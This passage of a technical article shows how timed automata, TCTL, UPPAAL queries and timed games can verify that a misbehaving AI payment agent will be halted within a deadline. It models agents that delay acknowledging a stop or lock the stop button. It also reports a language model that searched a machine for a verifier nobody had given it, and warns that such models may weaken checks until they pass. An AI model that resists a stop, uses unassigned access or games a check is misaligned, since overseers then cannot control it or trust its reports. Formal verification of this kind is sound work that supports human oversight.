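The 118 s bound depends on the invariant h ≤ 90, which forces the person to respond within 90 s of the alarm. If the modeller deletes this invariant but keeps the guard h ≥ 20, the person may issue the stop at any time from 20 s after the alarm, or never. The possibility formula is still true for every t ≥ 31, because the quickest path is still available. But there is now also a path on which the person never responds and the agent keeps making payments, so the inevitability formula is false for every t.

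Small differences in how a modeller writes "may ignore the alarm" can also change the result for possibility. The table compares five versions of the example.

| Version of the model | Halt possible within t | Halt inevitable within t |
|---|---|---|
| Person always responds after 20 to 90 s | from t = 31 | from t = 118 |
| Person may respond at any time after 20 s, or never | from t = 31 | for no t |
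| Person may respond after 20 to 90 s, or never | for no t | for no t |
| Stop button is disconnected | for no t | for no t |
| Person may never respond, but the stop service acts by itself 90 s after the alarm | from t = 31 | from t = 118 |

The third version has the guard 20 ≤ h ≤ 90 and no invariant, so once h passes 90 the person can never take their only edge. The agent is still misbehaving at that point, so AG requires a path to a halt from there too, and none exists. A real system would behave like this if the person's login expired 90 s after the alarm and nobody could renew it.

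Such faults are the reason to check the possibility formula. In the second version of the model, the button works but the person may neglect it, while in the fourth the button does nothing. The inevitability formula is false for both, so it doesn't distinguish a working button from a broken one. The possibility formula is true for the second and false for the fourth, with no assumption about how reliable people are. It is also false if the agent can reach a state in which it has disabled the stop service, however unlikely that state is.

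In *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport asks what use it is to prove that something might happen, such as that a user can press a key and the letter may then appear on the screen. A later note on the paper answers that such proofs are sanity checks: if nobody can push the button in a mathematical model of a cash machine, the model is wrong. For a shutdown, a failed check can reveal either a mistake in the model or a real design that has cut people off from the control.

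But the possibility formula does not limit damage, because it stays true throughout a run in which a halt is always 31 s away and never comes. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, needs a bound that also holds on the slow paths. Anyone who claims that the agent can make bad payments for at most two minutes therefore has to establish inevitability and give evidence for every upper limit in the model. That evidence may be hard to get for the 90 s human response. The last version in the table avoids the need for it by starting a timer at the alarm and revoking the credentials automatically if no command has come after 90 s, so the claim depends on the timer instead of the person's attention.

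### Why possibility needs a branching logic

Linear temporal logic has no equivalent of AG EF p, as Alur also notes, and adding time bounds does not change this, because a linear formula is still evaluated on one run at a time. In Company A's version of the payment system, the person may respond to the alarm or ignore it forever. Company B has the same system with a disconnected stop button, so its model lacks the person's stop! edge. Every run of B's system is also a run of A's in which the person does not respond. Any linear formula that is true of A's system is therefore also true of B's. But a halt is always possible in A's system and never in B's, so no linear formula can express that a halt is always possible.

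Engineers who use linear logics have partial substitutes. They can check the formula "the system never halts". If the tool refutes it with a run that halts, this shows that a halt is possible from the initial state, but not that it remains possible from every later state. Lamport's paper gives a method for proving "always possible" properties of specifications in a linear-time formalism, although the logic has no formula for them.

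Metric temporal logic (MTL) extends linear temporal logic with time bounds, roughly as TCTL extends CTL. It can express inevitability, as G(misbehaving → F≤118 halted). Bouyer and Laroussinie write the requirement "the alarm comes within 10 time units of a problem" in both logics, and the two formulas differ only in the letter A. But MTL is harder to check. Under continuous time, no algorithm can decide for every timed automaton and MTL formula whether the automaton satisfies the formula. Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues explain in *Timed Temporal Logics* (2017) that the proof relies on MTL's ability to require two events exactly one time unit apart. A restricted version, metric interval temporal logic, forbids such exact distances and is decidable.

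### Strict bounds, lower bounds and moments between events

AF≤118 halted holds from the least favourable state in the example, but AF<118 halted does not, because the slowest run halts at exactly 118 s. If the model instead required some time, however short, to pass between a poll and the start of misbehaviour, every run would halt in less than 118 s and the strict formula would hold, but it would still fail for any smaller t. EF behaves the same way at 31 s. The difference is too small to measure, but it changes a model checker's result and can mislead someone searching for the smallest t that works.

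Lower bounds are needed if the system can resume. AF≤118 halted requires only one halted moment on each path, so a system that halts and restarts a second later satisfies it. Suppose that the company adds an edge from Halted to a new location, Reopened, in which the agent has access again, and that it wants at least 600 s for a review between revocation and reopening. Three formulas look plausible:

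- EF≥600 reopened states that on some path the system is reopened at some moment 600 s or more from now. It doesn't forbid an earlier reopening.
- AG(halted → AG<600 ¬reopened) forbids reopening altogether. It applies at every halted moment, including the one just before access would return.
- AG(revoking → AG<600 ¬reopened) expresses the requirement. The stop service is in Revoking until the credentials are gone, so the last moment to which the formula applies is the revocation itself, and the system must stay closed for 600 s after that.

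Tools also differ in which moments they examine. TCTL's original semantics is continuous, so it covers every moment on a path, but some tools use a pointwise semantics, which covers only the moments at which something happens. *Sound and complete timed CTL model checking of timed Kripke structures* (Lepri, Ábrahám and Ölveczky, 2015) illustrates the difference with a system whose first event comes after 3 time units. The formula AF[1,2] true requires only that every path contain a moment between times 1 and 2, yet it fails under the pointwise semantics because no event falls in that interval. Similarly, if a system halts at 100 s and nothing else happens until 200 s, a pointwise check for a halted moment between 120 and 150 s will fail.

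For a large class of models, Lepri and colleagues remove the discrepancy by splitting long delays into short steps. Each step is half the greatest common divisor of all the delays in the model and all the bounds in the formula. With delays of 12 and 20 and bounds of 12 and 24, the divisor is 4, so each step lasts 2 time units. They prove that a pointwise check of the split model then gives the same answers as the continuous semantics.

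### Checking a design and finding one

Alur and colleagues gave an algorithm that decides whether any given timed automaton satisfies any given TCTL formula. It adds the formula's clocks to the automaton's and sorts the states into Alur and Dill's finitely many classes. States in the same class satisfy the same parts of the formula, so the algorithm can label whole classes much as a CTL model checker labels states. However, the number of classes grows steeply with the number of clocks.

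A formula is satisfiable if some system could satisfy it. Satisfiability matters when several departments write requirements for the same agent. One might demand a halt within 60 s of misbehaviour, while another forbids any halt until two managers have had 90 s to confer. No design can meet both demands, and a program that detected every such conflict would be useful. For CTL, an algorithm can decide satisfiability, and researchers have used it to generate the skeleton of a program directly from its specification. For TCTL, Alur proved that satisfiability is undecidable, even when restricted to systems that a finite timed automaton can describe.

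The proof uses two-counter machines, which are simple computers that can carry out any computation. It translates each machine into a TCTL formula in which one time unit stands for one step. The number of moments within that unit at which a certain label is true represents the value of a counter. Because time is dense, a unit can hold any number of these moments, and the formula uses bounds of the form "exactly 1 time unit later" to copy them from one step to the next. A finite timed automaton can satisfy the formula only if the machine eventually stops, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it stops.

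This result depends on equality constraints. Bouyer and colleagues report that without them, it becomes decidable whether some timed automaton satisfies a TCTL formula. A requirement such as "halted within 118 s" uses ≤, so a set of shutdown deadlines can stay within the decidable part of the logic.

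## Writing and checking the deadline in UPPAAL

Researchers at Uppsala and Aalborg universities develop UPPAAL, a model checker for networks of timed automata. Users draw the automata in an editor, step through runs in a simulator and submit queries to a verifier. The five automata of the payment example need almost no changes. The deadline takes more work because UPPAAL supports only part of TCTL and has no operators with time bounds.

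### The payment example as a UPPAAL network

A UPPAAL model consists of templates, each describing one kind of component, and a list of the copies that make up the system. The payment example needs one copy of each of five templates, which share these declarations:

```
clock a, m, h, s, p, z;
bool bad = false;
chan pay, alarm, stop, revoke;
broadcast chan onset, halt;
```

Each row of the table is one edge. The third column gives the invariant of the location where the edge starts.

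| Template | Edge | Invariant | Guard | Channel | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Normal → Normal | a ≤ 2 | a == 2 | pay! | a = 0 |
| Agent | Normal → Misbehaving | a ≤ 2 | | onset! | bad = true |
| Agent | Misbehaving → Misbehaving | a ≤ 2 | a == 2 | pay! | a = 0 |
| Monitor | Watching → Watching | m ≤ 10 | m == 10 and not bad | | m = 0 |
| Monitor | Watching → Raising | m ≤ 10 | m == 10 and bad | | m = 0 |
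| Monitor | Raising → Done | m ≤ 5 | | alarm! | |
| Person | Idle → Deciding | | | alarm? | h = 0 |
| Person | Deciding → Done | h ≤ 90 | h ≥ 20 | stop! | |
| StopService | Ready → Revoking | | | stop? | s = 0 |
| StopService | Revoking → Done | s ≤ 5 | s ≥ 1 | revoke! | |
| Payment | Open → Open | | | pay? | |
| Payment | Open → Settling | | | revoke? | p = 0 |
| Payment | Settling → Settling | p ≤ 8 | | pay? | |
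| Payment | Settling → Halted | p ≤ 8 | | halt! | |
| Payment | Halted → Halted | | | pay? | |

The monitor's guards use the shared variable `bad` to check whether the agent is misbehaving. The channels `onset` and `halt` mark the start and end of the deadline for an observer automaton, which the next steps add. None of the five existing components receives on them. Both are broadcast channels, so the sender can proceed even if no automaton is ready to receive. On an ordinary channel, the agent could start to misbehave only when the observer was ready, and the model would lose some of the runs it is meant to test.

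### What the queries can ask

UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* defines five kinds of yes-or-no query, and UPPAAL's *Syntax of Symbolic Queries* adds three that return numbers. In the table, p and q are conditions on locations, variables and clocks.

| Query | Meaning | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `E<> p` | Some run reaches p | `E<> Payment.Halted` | true |
| `A[] p` | p holds in every reachable state | `A[] (Payment.Halted imply bad)` | true |
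| `A<> p` | Every run reaches p | `A<> Payment.Halted` | false |
| `E[] p` | On some run, p always holds | `E[] not bad` | true |
| `p --> q` | Whenever p holds, q follows on every path | `bad --> Payment.Halted` | true |
| `sup{p}: x` | Upper limit of x while p holds | `sup{Person.Deciding}: h` | 90 |
| `inf{p}: x` | Lower limit of x while p holds | `inf{StopService.Done}: s` | 1 |
| `bounds{p}: x` | All intervals of x while p holds | `bounds{Payment.Settling}: p` | 0 to 8 |

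The third query is false because the agent may behave normally forever, in which case nobody stops it. The `bounds` query first appeared in test version 5.1.0-beta5, so the stable version 5.0.0 lacks it.

The conditions may not contain E or A, except in the leads-to query `p --> q`, which is short for `A[] (p imply A<> q)`. González, Cristiá and Luna (2024) point out in *Verification of Quantitative Temporal Properties in RealTime-DEVS* that the operators also take no time bounds. The inevitability requirement, AG(misbehaving → AF≤118 halted), can still be written without its time bound, because leads-to can express that a halt always follows. The possibility requirement, AG(misbehaving → EF≤t halted), cannot be written even without its bound.

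A modeller looking for a query that UPPAAL will accept can miss the difference between "possible" and "inevitable". On the tool's mailing list, Panahi (2024), in *How to check a simple LTL formula in a TA*, asked why a query of the form `A[] (p imply E<> q)` produced a syntax error. Marius Mikučionis, one of UPPAAL's developers, replied that the tool does not support nested quantifiers and suggested leads-to. This suited Panahi, who required that q eventually happen. But leads-to checks whether q is inevitable, not whether it is possible, so it is the wrong query for checking whether a stop button still works.

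### Measuring the deadline with an observer

An observer automaton recovers the lost number. It has four locations and the clock z:

- From Idle, it takes an edge with `onset?` to Waiting and resets z.
- From Waiting, it takes an edge with `halt?` to Arrived.
- Arrived is an urgent location, which means that no time can pass there, so the observer moves on to Finished at the same instant.

None of its locations has an invariant, so it never forces the other automata to act. Three queries then cover the deadline:

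```
A[] (Observer.Waiting imply z <= 118)
bad --> Payment.Halted
sup{Observer.Waiting}: z
```

The first query is true, which means the observer is never still waiting more than 118 s after onset. This is a claim about individual states, so UPPAAL only has to search the reachable states. David and Larsen recommend this pattern in *More Features in UPPAAL* and note that it takes less computation to check than a query about what eventually happens. In this model, the query is equivalent to AG(misbehaving → AF≤118 halted), provided that time can always advance. The agent starts to misbehave at most once and the halt is permanent, so a system that meets the deadline from onset also meets it from every later moment.

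The leads-to query checks that the halt arrives. If someone mistakenly deletes the person's `stop!` edge but leaves the invariant h ≤ 90 in place, the person can neither wait nor act once h reaches 90, and time in the model stops. The observer's clock never passes 105, so the first query holds even though the system cannot halt. But the leads-to query fails, because UPPAAL counts a run that gets stuck before reaching `Payment.Halted` as a violation.

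The `sup` query returns 118. It needs the condition `Observer.Waiting` because z keeps running after the halt and would otherwise have no upper limit. UPPAAL also reports whether the clock can reach the limit or only approach it, which determines whether AF<118 also holds. Before such queries existed, modellers had to find the bound by trial and error. David and Larsen describe guessing 1000, 500, 250 and so on for a model of trains that share a bridge. In their model with six trains, `inf` and `sup` give the shortest and longest times from a train's approach to its crossing, which are 7 and 125 time units.

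An observer query can also be true because nothing ever triggers the observer. If a mistake in the agent's template made misbehaviour unreachable, the observer would stay in Idle and the query would hold however short the deadline was. Checking that `E<> Observer.Waiting` holds rules this out.

### Reading the counterexample at 117 seconds

The first query is false with 117 in place of 118. UPPAAL can then produce a trace that leads to the violation, if the user has switched on diagnostic traces. David and Larsen list three settings: any trace, the one with the fewest steps, or the one that takes the least time. The shortest trace here has 63 actions, and 58 are routine payment requests. The table shows the other five, which lead to the violation, at their latest possible times.

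| Time since onset | Action or state | Time spent on the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent starts to misbehave as a polling interval begins | |
| 10 s | The monitor polls and finds the misbehaviour | 10 s |
| 15 s | The monitor raises the alarm | 5 s |
| 105 s | The person issues the stop | 90 s |
| 110 s | The stop service revokes the credentials | 5 s |
| Just after 117 s | The payment system is still in Settling | more than 7 s |

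The simulator displays constraints on clocks and on the differences between them, such as z > 117 and p ≤ 8, rather than times in this form, because UPPAAL handles many runs at once. Every run that fits this trace violates the query, and since the steps can add up to at most 118 s, each step must be within a second of its maximum.

The last state of the trace is usually the best place to start reading. Here the stop service has finished and the payment system is settling, so the credentials are gone but one accepted payment may still be on its way. The claimed bound was a second too short, though no component has failed. The engineer can either accept a bound of 118 or take a second off any step. A trace that ended with the person in Deciding and h at 400 would instead mean that the model lets the person ignore the alarm.

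A failed leads-to query may produce a trace with no last state. For example, if the person can ignore the alarm, `bad --> Payment.Halted` fails on an infinite run in which the agent keeps making payments. The simulator marks these repeating steps in red.

### What the observer cannot check, and tools that can

The observer measures time along one run, so it cannot establish that a halt remains possible from every state. The query `inf{Observer.Arrived}: z` returns 21, the time in seconds from onset to halt on the fastest run, but the possibility requirement holds only for deadlines of 31 s or more. The query does return 31 if the modeller allows misbehaviour to begin only when m is 0, just after a poll, but the modeller must already know that this is the worst moment, because the query does not find it.

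This limitation can hide a fault. The table applies the queries to four of the earlier versions of the example, including the one where the person's login expires 90 s after the alarm. The last version lacks both the person's invariant and the `stop!` edge, so time does not stop.

| Property | Always responds | May ignore the alarm | Login expires | Button disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `E<> Payment.Halted` | true | true | true | false |
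| `bad --> Payment.Halted` | true | false | false | false |
| `A[] (Observer.Waiting imply z <= 118)` | true | false | false | false |
| AG EF halted (UPPAAL rejects it) | true | true | false | false |

The three accepted queries give the same results for a working button that someone may neglect and for one that stops working after 90 s. Only AG EF halted distinguishes the two. An engineer can check for the expiry by asking whether the person is ever still in Deciding with h above 90, but must already suspect the fault to do so.

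Other tools accept the nested formula. Bourahla (2009) reports in *Verification of Complex Real-time Systems Using Rewriting Logic* that Kronos, a model checker from the 1990s, supports TCTL, while UPPAAL supports only a very limited part of it. Kronos no longer appears to be maintained. Lepri and colleagues built a TCTL checker for Real-Time Maude, where the modeller describes a system with rewrite rules, including rules for the passage of time. The payment example would need rewriting in that form, and it is unclear whether the checker is still maintained. RED, another research tool, could check TCTL extended with events and fairness conditions by 2004, but its current status is also unclear.

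Of the available options, UPPAAL's own shows the clearest signs of current work. Jensen, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions*, implemented a logic that contains all of TCTL, including nested quantifiers and formula clocks. UPPAAL's download page offers a separate build for this logic, dated 3 July 2026 and based on a test version of the main tool. According to the same page, free licences are only for academic institutions, so a company would have to buy a licence to check its own payment agent.

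### A safety system that cuts the power

The most detailed published parallel to the payment example is a system for switching off electricity. *Model Checking Timed Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lahtinen, 2008) used UPPAAL to check Falcon, a safety instrumented system made by the Finnish company UTU. Such systems combine sensors, a controller and switches or valves to bring an industrial process to a safe state. Falcon monitors electrical switchgear for arcs, which can injure people and destroy equipment. When its light and current sensors raise an alarm together, it signals circuit breakers to cut the power. If the alarm persists after a set delay because a breaker has failed, Falcon trips secondary breakers that cut off a larger area.

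The controller is a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that repeats a cycle of reading its inputs, computing, and updating its outputs. Lahtinen modelled a configuration with seven inputs and eight breakers. Any of the four primary breakers could fail, but Lahtinen assumed the secondary breakers always worked, reasoning that the controller's reaction hardly matters if every breaker involved is broken.

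Lahtinen built two versions of the model. In the discrete-time version, the controller runs at fixed intervals and measures delays by counting cycles. In the continuous-time version, it can run at any moment and measures delays with clocks. The continuous-time version allows everything the real controller can do, and also much that it can't, such as running infinitely often in zero time. So if no run of this version reaches a bad state, no run of the real controller does either, provided the model is otherwise correct.

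That freedom ruled out leads-to queries for the continuous-time model. The controller can act forever while time stands still, in which case no breaker ever cuts the power, so a query that the power is eventually cut would fail for an unrealistic reason. Lahtinen replaced three such properties with observers and time limits. One observer reaches a certain location only after both alarm signals from a zone have stayed on for more than 170 time units, which allows 120 for the controller's delay and 50 for the secondary breaker. UPPAAL then checks that the system is never in that location with the alarm still on and both the primary and the secondary breaker closed. Like the payment deadline, this limits the time for a whole chain of steps, including the backup.

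The table gives simplified forms of the five properties and the time UPPAAL took to check each. The middle columns are for discrete-time models in which the controller runs 2, 6 or 12 times while a breaker opens.

| Property | 2 runs | 6 runs | 12 runs | Continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secondary breaker cuts only if a primary one is broken | 1 min 11 s | 32 min | 16 h 27 min | 30 min |
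| A primary breaker cuts only after a light and current alarm | 1 min 11 s | 39 min | 16 h 28 min | 30 min |
| An alarm disappears or a breaker cuts | 1 min 19 s | 43 min | 19 h 10 min | 1 h 6 min |
| A long alarm leads a secondary breaker to cut | 2 min 19 s | 1 h 38 min | over 20 h | 2 h 40 min |
| A longer alarm leads to a cut in all zones | 2 min 7 s | 1 h 27 min | out of memory | 2 h 39 min |

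Lahtinen reports no violation of any property. However, a PC with 1.5 GiB of available memory could not finish checking the last two properties in the discrete-time model at 12 controller runs per breaker opening. The real controller runs at least 50 times while a breaker opens, so the discrete-time model could not be checked at a realistic speed. Checking the less exact continuous-time model at that speed finished within three hours. Removing the three light inputs, which did not change the controller's outward behaviour, cut the longest continuous-time check to about 16 minutes.

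Someone modelling a stop service faces the same choice, between a monitor that may poll at any moment up to 10 s after the last poll and one that polls exactly every 10 s. The first model covers more designs, and the 118 s bound still holds. Lahtinen also warns that observers are not straightforward to write and that it is hard to be sure they are correct.

*Model Checking Embedded Control Software* (Frits, 2010) describes a similar project that did find violations. Frits modelled part of the firmware of an uninterruptible power supply, which keeps equipment running when the mains fail, and derived specifications from ten failure cases. UPPAAL found that the model violated two of these specifications.

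### When a language model builds the model

In October 2026, Dolog, Larsen and two colleagues at Aalborg University, some of them UPPAAL developers, published *UPPAAi*. The paper describes a tool that lets a language model, Anthropic's Claude, do much of this work by editing UPPAAL models, writing queries and running the verifier. It reports seven case studies, each a single session, in which the user wrote 4 to 12 prompts and Claude made 13 to 70 calls to UPPAAL.

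In one session, the user asked whether a conveyor belt sorted boxes correctly. The controller started a clock when a black box passed a sensor and pushed the box off the belt when the clock reached 75. UPPAAL confirmed that black boxes could stay on the belt. Claude explained that a second black box could reset the clock before the first one reached the pusher, and gave each box its own timer. The session took 17 minutes and included 59 tool calls. Nine failed, eight of them because a check that had timed out was still blocking the tool.

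The payment observer could develop the same fault. If the agent could resume after a false alarm and misbehave again, a modeller might add an edge that resets z at every onset of misbehaviour. A second onset would then erase the time elapsed since the first, and the query could pass while the earlier misbehaviour was still unresolved.

Claude also made mistakes, which UPPAAL exposed:

- In a standard protocol for sharing a resource, it predicted that removing an invariant would let two processes use the resource at once. A guard still prevented this. The change did cause a deadlock, in which nothing can happen any more.
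- For a network that sends data in fixed time slots, it predicted that a message would miss its deadline with a probability of 1 in 64. UPPAAL's simulations put the figure between 2.7% and 3.8%, and an exhaustive check found a second failing combination, which makes it 2 in 64.
- In the same session, three simulation results contradicted other results or predictions. Each time the cause was a defect in Claude's own version of the model for simulation. In one, a transition that should have been possible never happened.

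These corrections are the strongest evidence in the paper because, unlike the claims about productivity, they did not depend on anyone's opinion of Claude's work. Dolog and colleagues say that Claude fixed a faulty traffic model that they had repeatedly failed to fix, but they had no comparison group and describe their conclusions as judgements, not measurements. UPPAAL also checks only the model it receives. Claude's claim that eight timers suffice for the conveyor belt rested on an argument that UPPAAL had not checked, and Dolog and colleagues warn that a language model can choose the wrong abstraction or weaken a query until it passes.

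Claude's access to the computer also needs limits. During the network session, it searched the machine for UPPAAL's command-line verifier and used it to test variants outside the editor, although nobody had set this up. The researchers say this could leak information. Their alternative is a chat window inside UPPAAL, which gives the language model access only to UPPAAL's own functions.

To guard against empty results, Dolog and colleagues recommend trusting a property only after it has failed on a deliberately broken model. They broke the conveyor belt model by going back to a single timer, and the properties failed as expected. For the payment agent, lengthening the polling interval from 10 to 11 s should make the 118 s query fail and raise the `sup` result to 119. Deleting the person's `stop!` edge should make the leads-to query fail, with or without the invariant. If either change doesn't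 affect the results, the model or the queries are wrong, and the original "true" is not evidence that the agent will stop in time.

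## Whether the human can force the stop in time

Two possible versions of the payment agent differ in who controls whether it halts. In the first, the person on duty has control, because the stop button always works but the person may ignore the alarm. In the second, the agent has control. The person always responds within 90 s, but the stop service revokes the credentials only after the agent acknowledges the command, which the agent may put off forever. TCTL gives the same results for both versions: a halt is always possible within 31 s, but there is no deadline by which it is inevitable.

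TCTL can't express whether the human can force the stop in time because it doesn't record who makes each choice. An EF property requires only that some run reaches the stop in time, so it can hold even if the stop depends on the agent's cooperation. An AF property requires every run to do so, so it can fail just because the human hesitates, even if the design is sound. Checking what the human can force requires a model that specifies who makes each choice.

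### Timed games

A timed game is a timed automaton in which each edge belongs to a player, who alone decides whether and when to take it. In the payment example, the person controls the edge that issues the stop, and the agent, monitor, stop service and payment system control the rest.

A strategy tells a player what to do in every state. Jensen and colleagues define it as a rule that assigns to each combination of locations and clock values either one of the player's available actions or the instruction to wait. For example, the person could follow the strategy "wait until h = 20, then issue the stop". The outcomes of a strategy are all the runs that can occur when the player follows it and the other players act freely. A coalition is a group of players who coordinate their strategies.

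*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman) turned this idea into a logic, ATL, which replaces "all paths" and "some path" with the possible outcomes of a game. Its main operator is ⟨⟨S⟩⟩, and the formula ⟨⟨S⟩⟩F p means that coalition S has a strategy that makes p eventually true on every outcome. *Timed alternating-time temporal logic* (Henzinger and Prabhu, 2006) added the freeze operator, giving timed ATL (TATL), and allowed only strategies that do not stop time from advancing. The UPPAAL implementation lacks this restriction, but the payment model has no loop that a player could use to stop time.

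The outcome can also depend on whether the person or the agent acts first. In *The Element of Surprise in Timed Games*, de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2003) study games in which two players simultaneously choose an action and a delay each. The action with the shorter delay happens, and if the delays are equal, either action may happen. They prove that in some of these games neither player can force a win. Suppose the agent can lock the stop button from 20 s after the alarm, which is also when the person can first press it. If both act at once, either may come first, so the person can't force a halt and the agent can't force a lockout. Finding that the person can't force a halt is therefore weaker than finding that the agent can prevent one, and an engineer should check both.

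De Alfaro and colleagues also keep each player's chosen delay secret, and they prove that some games can be won only with this secrecy. Many earlier definitions let a player react after every delay and so intercept the other's action just before it happened. If an AI can watch the operator's screen, the earlier definitions are the safer choice.

### Three deadlines for three questions

In TATL, the requirement that the person can always stop a misbehaving agent within t is:

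AG(misbehaving → ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F≤t halted)

As in TCTL, a formula clock w can replace the time bound:

AG(misbehaving → w.⟨⟨human⟩⟩[w ≤ t U halted])

Whenever the agent is misbehaving, the person must have a strategy that leads to a halt within time t of that moment.

In the worst case, the agent starts to misbehave just after a poll. The person's best strategy is to issue the stop as soon as the model allows, 20 s after the alarm. The other parts may be as slow as their invariants permit, so the longest run under this strategy takes 10 + 5 + 20 + 5 + 8 = 48 s. The formula is true for every t ≥ 48.

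| Deadline | Operator | Person | Other parts | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 s | EF | fastest | fastest | Can the system halt this soon if everything goes well? |
| 48 s | ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F | fastest | slowest | Can a prompt person halt it, however slow the rest is? |
| 118 s | AF | slowest | slowest | Will it halt, whatever anyone does? |

The other two operators are the extreme cases of ⟨⟨S⟩⟩. The deadline is 118 s with nobody in the coalition and 48 s with the person alone. Adding the stop service, which can then revoke the credentials after 1 s, lowers it to 44 s. Adding the monitor lowers it to 39 s, and adding the payment system lowers it to 31 s.

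The two versions at the start of this section now give different results. If the person may ignore the alarm, they can still force a halt within 48 s, but if the agent has to acknowledge the command, the person cannot force a halt within any time limit.

Training staff to respond faster can guarantee a timely halt only if the deadline is at least 48 s. Steps outside the person's control take up to 28 s, so a deadline of t leaves t − 28 s for the response. A company that wants a halt within 60 s needs staff who respond within 32 s of the alarm. A 40 s deadline would require a response within 12 s, but in the model no response comes before 20 s, so the company would have to poll more often or speed up another step.

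The 48 s figure assumes that the person can freely choose when to respond between 20 and 90 s, so it isn't a forecast. The person may spend part of that time reading the alarm or getting back to the desk, and a careful modeller would treat that part as controlled by the environment. If understanding the alarm takes between 20 and 50 s and the person can't control how long, the earliest deadline they can guarantee to meet rises to 78 s.

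### How the algorithm works

Jensen and colleagues' algorithm builds a dependency graph. Each vertex pairs a formula with a symbolic state, which consists of a location and a zone. A zone is a set of clock values defined by bounds on clocks and on the differences between them. Each vertex's value is the set of states where the algorithm has so far shown that the formula holds. Edges lead to the vertices this value depends on, such as those for parts of the formula or for states reachable by one action. All values start empty and grow until nothing changes. Because the algorithm builds the graph only as needed, it can stop as soon as it has an answer for the initial state. An optional extension also records states where the formula is definitely false, which lets the algorithm stop early in many cases where the formula fails.

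For ⟨⟨human⟩⟩, the algorithm adds a state to the set if the person can wait for some time and then either reach a halt or take an action that leads to a state already in the set. Every action that the other players could take in the meantime must also lead into the set. When time can't advance and the others have to act, the algorithm also adds the state if all their actions lead into the set.

Working backwards from the halt gives the following conditions for a 48 s deadline.

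| The system is in | The person can force a halt in time if |
|---|---|
| Settling | w − p ≤ 40 |
| Revoking | w − s ≤ 35 |
| Deciding | w − h ≤ 15 while h ≤ 20, and w ≤ 35 after that |
| Raising | w − m ≤ 10 |
| Watching, with the agent misbehaving | w ≤ m |

In Settling, for example, the last payment may take another 8 − p seconds, and w must still be at most 48 when it finishes. The condition for Deciding has two parts because the person must wait until h = 20 but can act immediately afterwards. In the last row, w is 0 when the stopwatch starts and m is never negative, so the condition always holds. With a deadline of 47 s, the condition would become w ≤ m − 1, which fails if the agent starts to misbehave less than a second after a poll.

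Model checkers usually save work by inclusion checking: when one symbolic state lies inside another and the formula is the same, they keep only the larger one. Jensen and colleagues first add inclusion checking to their graph, then replace it with a simpler expansion abstraction. Whenever the algorithm creates a vertex, it enlarges the zone to all clock values that the location's invariant allows. Each pair of a location and a formula then needs only one vertex, so inclusion checks are unnecessary. The algorithm may explore transitions that no real run could take, but the answer for the relevant states stays the same.

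Tests of the algorithm covered 236 combinations of a model and a query, with models from three families: trains sharing a bridge, cowboys who must reload between shots, and a protocol by which computers reach agreement. One query, which has the same form as the shutdown formula, is whether three of the computers can ensure, whenever they agree, that they keep agreeing. They can if the network has at most five computers.

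Inclusion checking made the algorithm more than ten times faster than the basic version. The expansion abstraction made it almost ten times faster again on the hardest queries, but slower on queries that take less than about a second.

UPPAAL TIGA, the established tool for two-player timed games, could handle 150 of the 236 queries, often only after changes to the model. On hard queries from this group, the new algorithm was about as fast as TIGA with inclusion checking and almost ten times faster with the expansion abstraction. TIGA caught up when the abstraction was added to it too. The other 86 queries nest one coalition inside another, which TIGA doesn't support. The method looks practical for small models like the payment example, but none of the benchmarks is a shutdown procedure.

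### Writing the query in UPPAAL

The separate UPPAAL build for TATL, which runs on Windows and Linux, can check both the formula above and the possibility formula that ordinary UPPAAL rejects. According to UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*, each edge colour is a player, with eleven colours available. If the person's edges are green, the three deadlines become:

```
<<>> [] (not bad || w @ ([[ ]] [ (w <= 31) U Payment.Halted ]))
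<<>> [] (not bad || w @ (<< green >> [ (w <= 48) U Payment.Halted ]))
<<>> [] (not bad || w @ (<< >> [ (w <= 118) U Payment.Halted ]))
```

The empty coalition `<<>>` means "on all paths", and `w @` resets the formula clock. `[[S]]` means that coalition S cannot prevent what follows, so `[[]]` means "on some path". Lowering any of the three numbers by one should make its query false.

The result can be wrong unless the formula clock is a global clock that no automaton uses. The observer from the previous section already uses z, so the model needs the new clock w.

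The colour of the stop command also matters. The command has two edges, the person's `stop!` and the stop service's `stop?`, and in UPPAAL a coalition controls a synchronisation between players only if all of them belong to it. If `stop?` were red, the other side could delay the command until the person's 90 s ran out, and the smallest deadline for the second query would go back up to 118 s. Both edges should therefore be green, which is reasonable because the stop service can't refuse a command.

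Nesting also catches a fault that a simpler query misses. An engineer could keep the observer and use one of UPPAAL's two-player queries:

```
control: A[] (Observer.Waiting imply z <= 48)
```

This query is true if the person has a strategy that meets the deadline from the start. It is true even in the version where the person's login expires 90 s after the alarm, because a good strategy issues the stop long before then. The nested query is false for that version because it also covers states in which the person has already waited too long. That makes it the better check for an operator who was distracted and now wants to stop the agent.

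### What the person can see

Strategies in this logic can depend on anything in the model, including facts hidden from the overseer. If the company removes the monitor and lets the person stop the agent at any moment, the logic allows the strategy "issue the stop as soon as the agent misbehaves". The nested query then holds for every deadline of 13 s or more, the time that revocation and the last payment take. This result looks better than 48 s, but without the monitor nobody tells the person that the agent is misbehaving.

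Limiting the person to visible facts is not enough to fix this. The formula lets the person choose a new strategy in each misbehaving state, and "stop now" works there even as a blind guess. The requirement should instead fix one strategy at the start and forbid needless stops:

⟨⟨human⟩⟩AG((misbehaving → AF≤t halted) ∧ (halted → misbehaving))

Without the monitor, a person who sees only an unchanging screen has no such strategy for any t. Once the monitor is restored, the person can follow "stop 20 s after the alarm" using only what they can see, so the 48 s figure still holds.

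This is not a TATL formula, because TATL allows only one temporal operator after each coalition. *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (Arias, Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) defines a logic that allows a whole TCTL formula there, and proves that it is strictly more expressive than TATL. The paper also distinguishes strategies by what players can see and remember. A player with perfect information sees every component's location, while one with imperfect information sees only their own. A player with perfect recall remembers all the locations visited so far, while one without it remembers only the current one.

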